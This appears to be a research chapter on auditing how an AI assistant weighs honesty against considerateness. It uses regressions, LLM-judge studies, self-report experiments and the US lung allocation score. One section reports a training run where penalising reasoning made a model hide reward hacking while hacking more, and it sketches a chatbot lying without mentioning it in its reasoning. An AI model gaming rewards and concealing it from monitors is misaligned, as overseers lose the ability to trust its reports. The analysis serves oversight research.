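In ordinary conversations, the more honest reply is often also the kinder one, so choosing it reveals little about how the system weighs honesty against kindness. If the differences in honesty and kindness between paired replies had a correlation of 0.9, an investigator would need about five times as many choices to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated differences (1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.3). It is therefore better to construct pairs in which the two differences vary independently than to collect pairs from ordinary conversations.

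The investigator also has to supply the scores, and the assistant's learned component may rate considerateness differently. If half the variance in the investigator's considerateness ratings is error, the coefficient for considerateness shrinks by about half relative to the one for rules. The estimated ratio would then be about 4.7 instead of 2.3, and the rules would look twice as important as they are.

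Data on human raters suggest that it can matter a lot whose criterion scores are used to predict a person's choices. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which four people compared the same chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall quality. They predicted that a person would prefer an answer overall if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Based on that person's own criterion scores, the prediction was wrong in 0.6 per cent of 2,707 comparisons. Based on the other three people's average scores, it was wrong in 28.8 per cent. People may adjust their criterion scores to fit their overall preference, which would make the first error rate too low, but the gap is still large.

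A weighted sum may also be the wrong model of the system. Suppose another assistant refuses any falsehood with a severity above 0.15 and otherwise picks the more considerate reply. Given the same pairs, it would accept every falsehood of 0.1 and refuse every falsehood of 0.2. The best-fitting ratio is 2, which wrongly implies that the assistant would accept a falsehood of 0.2 for any advantage above 0.4, when it would refuse whatever the advantage. The investigator could discover this by adding extreme pairs, such as a falsehood of 0.2 with an advantage of 0.9.

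Survey researchers face similar problems when they ask people to choose between options that differ in several ways. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Respondents tended to favour the proposal on the left, but each feature appeared equally often on both sides, so this did not bias the estimates. The study also tested whether the features' effects were additive and found a modest interaction between safety aims and government authority (p = 0.03), which could easily be due to chance when a study tests several interactions.

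### Inverse reinforcement learning

The regression ignores how each choice affects what happens later. Inverse reinforcement learning accounts for these effects by inferring a reward that would make an agent's whole course of action a good one. For a blended objective, this means comparing the components' expected future totals instead of their immediate scores.

An investigator who ignores later questions can misjudge the weights. In the extended version of case 4, the assistant gives the exact date because rounding it off would lead to a harder question. An investigator who considered only the first reply would conclude that the rules have a weight above 0.8, the flip point for that choice alone. One who also considered the second question would conclude only that the weight is above 0.5, which is consistent with the actual weight of 0.7.

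Even a perfect record of behaviour is compatible with many rewards. The customer assistant makes the same choices in the original four cases at every weight between 0.286 and 0.8, so those choices can't narrow the range further. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which action is best. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is better than any other. An investigator also can't distinguish an agent that values an outcome from one that values a step that always leads to it, unless they find a situation where one occurs without the other.

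Researchers get around this by making assumptions. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) estimates what a driver cares about from a single recorded manoeuvre. The method simulates other actions the driver could have taken and scores each outcome on five measures, such as distance from the car in front. It assigns higher rewards to outcomes closer to what the driver actually did, then uses linear regression to find the weights on the five measures that best reproduce those rewards.

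The method assumes that the driver was maximising a weighted sum of the chosen measures, and that outcomes similar to the real one would have pleased the driver nearly as much. Since there is only one real decision, most of the data come from the second assumption. Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 motorway scenes by checking whether it detected which cars were influencing each other. Detecting this influence is useful for explaining traffic, but it does not establish that the weights match the drivers' real priorities.

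### Language models that grade answers

Many rewards in training-time blends come from a language model that grades answers against written criteria. The model often gives a score for each criterion and then an overall verdict, without a formula that connects them. An investigator can look for one by regressing the verdicts on the scores.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, define schematic adherence as the share of variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores explain. They fit

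overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

and calculate

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the verdicts from their mean)

They also fit a version with squares and products of the scores, which can capture curves and interactions. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

The judges compared answers to 500 difficult questions from the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. Some judges ran both with and without written step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table cover two sets of compared models.

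| Judge | R², simple formula | R², with curves and interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

Schematic adherence ranged from 0.10 to 0.74. For the worst judge, the criteria it was supposed to apply left about 90 per cent of the variation in its verdicts unexplained.

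A judge can follow its criteria and still get a low figure. Judges were told to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question, so the weights could legitimately change. A judge that based its verdict entirely on safety for half the questions and entirely on style for the rest would be following the criteria perfectly. But if the two scores were uncorrelated and equally variable, its schematic adherence would be only 0.5.

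A high figure can also mislead. The judges produced all six scores in one response, so a judge might form an overall impression first and then choose criterion scores to match. Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations between criteria that were often above 0.93. When scores are this strongly correlated, a regression can't reliably show which criterion matters most, even if together they predict the verdict well. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of the compared models much the same.

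Combining verdicts can hide all this. When the benchmark combined them into one rating per model, the criteria explained 99.8 per cent of the variation. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to the rating method, which forces the models into a consistent order. Averaging over hundreds of questions probably contributes too, because it removes much of the noise in individual verdicts. Investigators who want to know how a judge decides should therefore fit the regression to single verdicts.

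In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) use √(1 − R²) to measure how far a judge departs from its criteria. It is 0.51 for the best judge in the table and 0.95 for the worst. They then add enough random noise to the judge's scores to limit how much the measured bias can affect the result. The measure counts all unexplained variation as bias, including any that comes from sensibly changing the weights between questions.

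The criterion scores depend partly on how the investigator asks for them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, and left the descriptions of quality unchanged. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. In 34 of the 35 combinations, judges agreed with their original scores less often after the reversal than when they repeated the task with the original scale. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave a summary the same score 97.7 per cent of the time on a repeat, but only 80.8 per cent with the scale reversed.

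### Conflicts that the criteria leave open

A list of criteria does not determine which of two answers is better when one is more complete and the other more concise. Someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for a judge picking a winner in such a case without stating this extra assumption.

To test for this, they gave judges the exact result for each of five criteria, so the judges did not have to assess the answers themselves. A judge could name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the criteria conflicted, the judge had to say that they did not settle the matter. The instructions explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

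Six open-weight models without step-by-step reasoning handled every clear win and tie correctly, but they picked a winner in between 9 and 81 per cent of the 1,345 conflicts. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two answers to see which of these choices were stable. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same, and all of them favoured the answer that won on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned this majority rule.

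Many of the other choices depended on position. GLM-4-9B, the most affected model, picked a winner in 1,091 conflicts in the original order. Its choice stayed the same after the order was swapped in only 176 conflicts, while in 766 it chose the same position both times and therefore picked the opposite option. In a regression on one order alone, some of that position bias would have looked like priorities.

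Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the judges had exact results to work from (2 violations in 9,720 judgements), but the problem persisted when they had to read the answers. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, judged 200 conflicts in both orders without instructions on how to make trade-offs. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations, and in 119 of those (29.8 per cent of the 400) it did not state the assumption behind its choice. With an explicit rule against deciding conflicts, it named no winners. The output format also changed, so the rule may not fully explain the difference.

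An explicit rule also depends on the accuracy of the scores it is applied to. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on real chatbot answers for which four human raters had all found the same conflict. Even with the rule, it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. It was still following the rule, because its own criterion scores contained no conflict. An investigator who tests only whether a judge's verdict follows from its scores would miss this kind of failure.

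A grader can therefore introduce priorities that appear nowhere in the formula for a blended moral objective. If a designer asks it for one score covering both honesty and considerateness, that score already reflects a trade-off between them before the designer applies any weight.

### Which values do language models put first?

Researchers have used forced choices to study language models' moral priorities. A good test must separate a model's priorities from its mistakes, because a model that breaks a promise may not have detected the promise.

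In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026), a model chooses between two workshops, one that would help more people and one with a stronger prior commitment, such as a promise. Separate factual questions test whether the model can identify which workshop helps more people and which has the stronger commitment. Each choice appears twice, with the workshops in both orders, and the stricter of two scores gives credit only if the model chooses the workshop that helps more people both times. A model that always picked the first option would get 50 per cent on the lenient score and zero on the strict one.

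*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a transplant. To compare priorities, it used eight patient profiles (28 possible pairs) and recorded how often each profile was chosen. The models' choices frequently depended largely on a single attribute. The study suggests that models may agree with people about which attributes count in a patient's favour but disagree about their relative importance. This resembles hidden dominance, although there are no nominal weights to compare the choices with.

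In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models chose between two next steps in medical cases, each representing a different ethical value. They put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. Such results depend on the cases, since models will choose a value more often if they give little weight to the values it is paired with or if little is at stake on the other side. Varying the stakes, as in the paired-choice regression, would show how much patient benefit it takes to outweigh an unequal distribution.

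Context also affects a model's choices. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how often models choose to break a moral rule in a base version of a scenario and in three variations of it. For comparison, it reports a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. The regression for the survey allows the rate of rule-breaking choices to vary by person and by scenario, so that a few unusual people or scenarios don't distort the estimated effect of context.

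*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) measured the priorities of ten models in two ways. It used a standard questionnaire, which describes people with various values in general terms, and a set of forced choices in concrete conflicts. Of the ten values measured, abstract ones tended to have lower priority in the conflicts than on the questionnaire, while personal and practical ones tended to have higher priority.

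On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction on a given value, only 1.6 more than the 6.2 expected if each model had moved up or down at random. All ten moved the same way on tradition and on benevolence, but they split evenly on achievement and security.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews such studies and concludes that language models have structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them. The priorities can shift, for example, when a test moves from multiple choice to open-ended answers. The paper adds that none of these studies followed a conflict beyond a single response. A trade-off rate from forced choices is therefore good evidence about similar forced choices, but weaker evidence about what a model will do in a long conversation.

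### Asking the system for its weights

Estimating weights from behaviour takes many choices, so it would be convenient if a system could report its weights directly. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this. None of the choices were moral, but each option was valued by a weighted sum of its attributes, as in a blended objective.

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision contexts, each with a named character making one type of choice. For example, Macbeth chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Within each context, the options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

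They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in total. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. To measure what the models had learned, they gave the models 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights from the answers with logistic regression. These learned weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked.

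Plunkett and colleagues asked each model to imagine making a decision as the character and to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They asked in separate conversations, so the model could not see its earlier choices and work out the weights from them. They averaged ten reports for each character.

| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
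| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports show that common sense was little help in guessing the weights. The trained models' reports were much better than guesses but far from precise. If weights and reports followed a bell curve, a model would correctly identify which of two attributes had the higher weight about 68 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.54, and about 77 per cent of the time at 0.75. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the regression estimated the weights from a limited number of choices, which introduces error.

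For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, whose weights the models had never seen stated. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results.

A final experiment tested whether the improvement carried over to preferences the researchers had not installed in the models. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new characters, based on their own ideas of what each character would like. Training on accurate reporting raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging because an investigator normally wants to know about preferences that nobody deliberately installed. However, these weights were not random, so the models could partly have guessed them from general knowledge of what people want.

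Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on choices may simply have taught the models to describe the matching preferences too. How a model arrives at an accurate report may not matter for diagnosing a blend, but it affects how widely its reports are likely to be accurate, and the study tested only choices between options with several attributes. The best correlation the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, so an accurate report would be unusual even from a person.

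*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can have an advantage in explaining itself. The researchers trained several models to explain the workings of Llama-3.1-8B and checked the explanations against experiments on it. In one task, the explainer had to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B's answer would change if part of the question were deleted, which is an ablation of the input. Llama-3.1-8B generally explained itself better than other models did, including more capable ones, though closely related models sometimes did about as well. As in the work by Plunkett and colleagues, the models needed training to give good explanations.

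Without such training, a model's description of itself may have little to do with its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers about their own traits with ratings of their responses, and found a gap between the two. People rated a sample of 300 responses as the main measure, and other language models rated all 2,500 as a secondary measure.

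### When training teaches a system to keep quiet

A system's written reasoning is another account of why it acts. In October 2026, Google published an example of how training can make that account less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's approach to the model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

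Google analysed a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

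If the 26 per cent is a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout training. This is evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although the comparison involves only two runs, and the run that penalized the reasoning was not part of any production model.

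The same thing could happen with a blended moral objective. Suppose a rule checker reads both the chatbot's reasoning and its reply, and deducts points whenever it finds evidence of a lie. The chatbot can avoid the penalty by telling the truth, or by lying without mentioning it in the reasoning. If it learns to lie this way, its account will make it look as if the rules drive its decisions even when they don't.

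### When a self-report is usable evidence

The training done by Plunkett and colleagues and by Google differed mainly in what it rewarded. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give reports that matched known weights, and the reports became more accurate. Google penalized what the model revealed, whether or not it was accurate, and the model's reasoning became less informative. A chatbot rewarded for claiming to put honesty first will probably learn to claim it, whether or not its choices reflect that priority.

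A system's self-report is usable if an investigator has checked that system's reports against its choices in similar decisions, and if its training has not rewarded it for describing itself favourably. The investigator must also ask specifically how much of one value the system would trade for another, because a ratio of regression coefficients measures that exchange rate.

Checking the system's reports against its choices takes more work than only asking, but the investigator doesn't have to check every area. They could estimate weights from choices in twenty areas, measure how well the reports match those weights, and use reports alone to decide which of the remaining areas to test next. If a report and a well-designed set of choices disagree, the choices are better evidence of what the system does.

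Outside investigators often can't find out how a system was trained. Even then, an admission that it takes shortcuts is worth following up, because a system has little to gain from inventing a fault. The lack of an admission is weak evidence that it takes none, since a system that has learned to hide its shortcuts may give the same account as one without any.

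## How can a designer check the weights, and what should follow from a mismatch?

A designer can only check a weight against a claim about what it does, so the first step in an audit is to write that claim down. Suppose the company that runs the customer assistant has announced that honesty counts for 70 per cent. The company might mean any of the claims in this table, and each needs its own measure and cases.

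| Claim | Measure | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A serious lie outweighs any gain in considerateness | Exchange rate | None, if the formula is available |
| The rules supply 70 per cent of the difference between replies | Average weighted gap | Random sample of ordinary decisions |
| The rules win at least 85 per cent of conflicts | Share of conflicts that follow the rules | Conflict cases |
| The rules prevent serious lies | Ablation | Decisions in which a serious lie is an option |

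If the company used the blend only in training, an auditor has to estimate the exchange rate from paired choices. To test whether the rules prevent lies, the auditor also has to train a second chatbot without them.

### Running the audit

The company should choose a measure and set a tolerance before anyone sees the results. It might decide, for example, that the learned component may win at most 15 per cent of conflicts. If the company chooses afterwards, it can easily find a measure that fits the weights it announced. The rules' share of the assistant's four decisions was 37.5, 74 or 83 per cent, depending on the method, and a company that had announced 70 per cent would be tempted to report the 74.

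The auditor then collects two separate sets of decisions. The first is a random sample of ordinary decisions, used to estimate how often the components conflict and how much each contributes overall. The second contains only conflict cases and is used to find which component determines the decision in them. The second set is needed because a random sample of modest size contains too few conflicts to answer that question. It is kept separate because adding extra conflicts to the random sample would inflate the estimated conflict rate.

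If 2 per cent of ordinary decisions are conflicts, the auditor needs about 20,000 decisions to find 400 conflicts. That is feasible for an action-time blend, because a program can compute both scores and flag the conflicts. Suppose the learned component wins 40 of the 400, or 10 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.029

or about 3 points, so the true rate probably lies between 7 and 13 per cent. That is within a tolerance of 15 per cent. If the company had set the tolerance at 12 per cent, the result would be inconclusive. Halving the margin would take four times as many conflicts, and therefore about 80,000 decisions.

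An audit of only 400 ordinary decisions would contain about 8 conflicts. If the learned component wins one conflict in ten, there is a 43 per cent chance it would win none of those 8.

The margin of 3 points is correct only if the conflicts are independent. Suppose the 400 conflicts come from 100 customers, four from each, and outcomes for the same customer have a correlation of 0.5. The 400 conflicts then carry only as much information as 160 independent ones, and the margin grows to nearly 5 points.

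An audit can't fully confirm a claim that allows no failures. If the learned component wins none of 400 independent conflicts, the auditor can conclude only that it wins fewer than about 0.75 per cent of such conflicts (3 divided by the number of cases, a standard approximation).

The company should repeat the audit whenever it updates the learned model or the assistant starts handling different cases. Suppose a new learned model ranks every pair of replies as the old one did, but the differences between their scores are half as large. In case 4, the learned gap between the rounded date and the exact one falls from 0.4 to 0.2. This lowers the flip point from 0.8 to 0.67, which is below the unchanged weight of 0.7, so the assistant now gives the exact date.

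### The US lung allocation score

In March 2023, the United States began ranking candidates for donated lungs by a weighted sum, the Lung Composite Allocation Score. Its ingredients are like those of a blended moral objective. Two parts come from statistical models that predict how long a patient would survive with and without a transplant, and the rest are points set by policy, such as priority for children. However, the score is a formula rather than a learning agent, and it mostly adds points for things that should count in a patient's favour. Public monitoring makes it possible to compare the weights with what happened to patients.

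| Attribute | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency (predicted survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Previous living donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Distance between hospitals | 10 | 15 |

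The earlier lung allocation system sorted candidates into groups, such as those within 250 nautical miles who had the same blood type as the donor, and used a survival score to rank them only within each group. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) fitted a choice model to past rankings to express those rules as a single score, in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*. An outside investigator can estimate an assistant's weights from its choices in much the same way.

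#### Choosing the weights

*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers helped the transplant network's lung committee choose the new weights. Committees had usually picked settings, simulated them and revised them if the results looked bad. The researchers started from the outcomes instead, because people find it easier to debate deaths and travel distances than weights.

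The simulator used real patient data from 2009 to 2011 and was slow to run. The method therefore draws many random sets of weights, simulates each one, and fits a linear formula that predicts each outcome from the weights. A program can then quickly find the weights that minimise deaths without making travel distance or differences in access between groups worse than under the old rules.

In the simulations, the best new policies prevented more than 100 deaths a year without increasing median distance. Distance weights below about 10 per cent increased travel but hardly reduced deaths, and higher weights led to more deaths, so the committee chose 10 per cent. For blood type, the researchers compared 10,000 random sets of weights and found that as the weight on biological disadvantages rose, candidates with type O blood received more transplants and everyone else received fewer. The committee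 used this result to justify a low weight of 5 per cent for blood type.

#### A weight of 5 that gave less than half a point

Candidates with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, about half of all donors. Type A candidates can accept 86 per cent. The score was meant to compensate for this, but it first converted the proportion of incompatible donors, p, into a rating:

rating = (100^p − 1) / 99

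The curve is so steep that a p of 0.5 gives a rating of only 9.1 per cent. Type O candidates therefore received 0.455 of the 5 available points, and type A candidates received 0.0455 (Swanner, 2023, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*). That difference could offset only about 30 days of predicted survival after a transplant.

The committee had considered giving blood type more weight. But simulations in 2021 predicted that type O candidates would receive transplants at a higher rate under every version of the new score, so a further increase seemed unfair to candidates with other blood types. Nikolaos Trichakis, one of the designers, told MIT Sloan that the new system was projected to be more equitable across blood groups.

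In the first three months, the share of transplants going to type O candidates instead fell to 35.4 per cent, from 45.8 per cent in the previous three months, according to Swanner, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. The fall of 10.4 points has a margin of error of about 5 points. Type O recipients were also more urgently ill at transplant than recipients with other blood types, though there had been no significant difference when they joined the list.

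Part of the explanation is that the old system had generally put candidates with the donor's blood type first. Without that preference, more type O lungs went to people with other blood types. The simulation had missed this because it let candidates receive lungs from incompatible donors. The live system correctly screened out those matches, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type* from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the policy.

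#### The correction and its results

To give type O candidates 5 points on the old curve by changing only the blood type weight, the network would have had to raise it to about 55. The committee's analysis found that changing the rating scale generally helped type O candidates more, without raising deaths on the waiting list. From 27 September 2023, type O candidates received the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. The weight stayed at 5, but the advantage of type O over type A was worth about 343 days of predicted survival instead of 30.

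The committee tested the new scale partly by re-ranking candidates in past matches. An investigator can replay an assistant's stored decisions in the same way. Swanner reports that the re-ranking predicted a median distance between hospitals of 409 nautical miles. The actual figure in the first three months was 417.

Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, compared transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting across three 163-day periods.

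| Blood type | Old system | New score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 256 | 218 | 263 |
| A | 324 | 470 | 437 |
| B | 353 | 518 | 479 |
| AB | 440 | 897 | 989 |

After the correction, type O candidates were back at their old rate (95 per cent confidence interval 243 to 283), but the other groups' rates had risen a great deal. A type O candidate's rate was 79 per cent of a type A candidate's under the old system, 46 per cent under the new score and only 60 per cent after the correction.

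By another measure, the correction seems to have more than restored the old balance. Type O recipients received 85.7 per cent of transplants from type O donors under the old system, 74.2 per cent under the new score and 88.9 per cent after the correction. Whether the correction worked therefore depends on what it was meant to restore: type O candidates' old rate, their position relative to others, or their share of type O lungs.

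None of this shows that the score is bad overall. Weiss and Hawkins found that the rate at which patients on the waiting list died or were removed for severe illness fell by 29 per cent in the score's first full year. They warn that changes in clinical practice may also have affected the results, since the report only compares the periods before and after the score was introduced.

#### Do the other weights describe contributions?

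The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, publishes the *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*. The guide describes the weights as percentages that reflect each attribute's "relative contribution" to the score, but the monitoring data do not support that description.

Medical urgency had a quarter of the weight. Weiss and Hawkins report that after the correction, half of all recipients had 0.71 urgency points or fewer out of 25, and the average was 4.2. This is because urgency points follow another steep curve. A patient expected to survive for half of the coming year without a transplant gets about 4 points, and one expected to survive for 30 days gets about 19. Urgency therefore adds little to most scores but can put the sickest patients far ahead. Candidates with at least 2.5 urgency points had the highest transplant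 rates.

The 20 points for children make no difference to a comparison between two adults, and children received less than 1 per cent of the transplants in the first year. But children were first in line in 11 per cent of matches, up from 4 per cent under the old system. Like a penalty for serious lies, these points rarely apply but have a large effect when they do.

Since the correction, blood type has had more influence than its weight suggests. In a table of 1,005 waiting candidates, HRSA gives a median score, excluding points for distance, of 25.2 for type O and 20.2 for type A. Nine in ten type A candidates scored lower than three-quarters of the type O candidates did. Most candidates differ so little on everything else that an attribute with about 5 per cent of the weight nearly separates the two groups. The list may exaggerate this, because high-scoring candidates leave it quickly.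 The separation matters only for lungs from type O donors, since type O candidates can't accept any others.

#### When people bypass the ranking

The weights affect patients only if organ-placement organisations follow the ranking. In October 2025, HRSA documented that offers made out of sequence had risen since the score began. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) acknowledges that this rise may have confounded the monitoring of type O candidates' access. The board postponed a further change for type O and voted to raise the weight on distance first, hoping that simpler logistics would reduce out-of-sequence offers.

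The vote was 30 to 2. According to the meeting summary from OPTN (2025), a short deadline had limited the modelling, which linked distance weights above 15 per cent to rising deaths on the waiting list. The lung committee said unanimously that it was uncomfortable changing the system then, because out-of-sequence offers were already declining, but it recommended a distance weight of 15 per cent if the board insisted on acting. The change took effect in May 2026 and expires after a year unless the board adopts it permanently.

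Every other weight shrank by 5.6 per cent, so a given difference in the distance rating now offsets 59 per cent more of any other rating than before. The network also adopted a new distance scale at the same time. The exchange rates among the other attributes are unchanged. For example, type O candidates' points fell from 5 to 4.72 but are still worth a year of predicted survival after a transplant. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha objected that nobody had modelled the combined effect of the three successive changes to blood-type scoring.

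### Responses to a mismatch

An audit can show that the system behaves badly, that the company has described it badly, or both. The right response depends on which problem the audit finds, and each of the four main options has a drawback.

#### Retuning the weights

Changing the weights until measured influence matches the stated share makes most sense when the designer promised a certain contribution, the scores are only weakly correlated, and the mix of cases is stable. When the scores are strongly correlated, a match may be impossible without negative weights.

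Retuning, even when possible, changes how the system treats individual cases. In the earlier example, where a serious lie is an option in 1 decision in 1,000, the rules have a weight of 0.7 but account for only 12 per cent of the variance. A weight of 0.91 would raise their share to 70 per cent. It would also stop the assistant from rounding off a date to spare a customer some worry, because that choice flips at a weight of 0.8. If serious lies later became an option in 2 per cent of decisions, the same weight would give the rules 98 per cent of the variance, and the designer would have to retune again.

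The lung committee's experience suggests checking the scores before the weights. If a component has too little influence because its scale gives most cases similar scores, correcting the scale can fix the problem directly. The designer still has to check the new exchange rates, since changing a scale alters them just as changing a weight does.

#### Normalising or voting

Two scores may have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider agents whose designers are unsure which moral theory is right. A designer might have 70 per cent confidence, or credence, in a theory based on rules and 30 per cent in one based on well-being. To keep the theory with the larger scores from dominating, Ecoffet and Lehman propose "proportional say", which makes a theory's influence depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores.

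In Ecoffet and Lehman's first method, Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes and uses some of them at each step for or against the available actions. The system weights each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Theories learn to vote strategically, which causes two problems. A theory has no more influence when it has more at stake, because it uses its whole budget anyway. An action that is no theory's favourite also can't win, so an agent choosing among a blunt truth, an evasive answer and a comforting lie might never pick the evasive answer, even if it was a good compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman also found that training often failed to settle into a stable outcome.

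Their alternative, variance voting, requires sincere votes. It divides each theory's expected future totals by their typical spread across the available actions, then applies the credences. With the spreads held fixed, the result is a weighted sum with

weight of theory i = Cᵢ / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence and σᵢ is the square root of the variance across actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets.

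Variance voting suits theories that can't be compared in any other way, but it makes the exchange rate between them depend on how often each kind of situation comes up. With credences of 0.7 for the customer assistant's rules and 0.3 for its learned component, and a typical learned gap of 0.2, variance voting is equivalent to a weight of 0.77 on the rules if serious lies are an option in 2 per cent of decisions. If they are an option in only 0.1 per cent, the spread of the rule score is smaller and the equivalent weight rises to 0.94. The assistant would then refuse to round off the date, only because serious lies had become rarer.

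Extra options can also affect the result, since they change the spread. Ecoffet and Lehman found variance voting more vulnerable than Nash voting to options that should make no difference.

#### Replacing the sum with an order or a condition

If a designer never wants considerateness to excuse a serious lie, the system can discard every reply that contains one, as long as an honest reply is available, and use the weighted sum to choose among the rest. The assistant already behaves this way at a weight of 0.7, but an explicit rule would still hold if someone later changed the weight, and the company could describe it in one sentence. Conditional rewards can serve a similar purpose in training.

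The drawback is a sharp boundary. If the rule checker wrongly classifies a harmless reply as a serious lie, a higher learned score can't make up for the error. A designer also has to decide where "serious" begins, and two replies on either side of that line may be almost the same.

The old lung allocation system shows a benefit and a drawback of an explicit order. Its groups generally protected type O candidates' access to type O lungs, and the small number of points that later replaced the groups did not provide the same protection. But a very sick patient with a compatible blood type could rank below a much healthier one whose blood type was identical to the donor's, which the weighted score was partly meant to prevent. A designer considering an explicit order should therefore examine cases near each boundary, just as a designer using a sum should examine the flip points.

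#### Keeping the weights and correcting the description

When the decisions are right and only the description is wrong, the company could replace "honesty counts for 70 per cent" with, for example, a statement that the assistant never prefers a serious lie to a reply that breaks no rule, that it may accept a slight inaccuracy for a much more considerate reply, and that the learned component won 10 per cent of conflicts in a recent sample, give or take 3 points.

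Revising the description takes the least work, but it leaves every decision as it was, including any bad ones. A more accurate account of the blood-type points would not have helped the type O candidates who lost access to lungs. A designer should choose this response only after examining the conflict cases and judging that the system resolved them well. The new description also needs updating after each audit, and readers may find it harder to follow than a single percentage.

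### Tuning to the audit measure

Once a designer adjusts a system to reach a target on some measure, that measure is weaker evidence about the system. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper applies the law to US heart allocation, where the rules create incentives around the use of particular heart pumps.

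A designer can meet a target for influence without changing any decision. When a serious lie is an option in 1 decision in 1,000, making the penalty for it 4.1 times as large would raise the rules' share of the variance from 12 to 70 per cent. But the assistant already rejected all those lies, so customers would receive the same replies.

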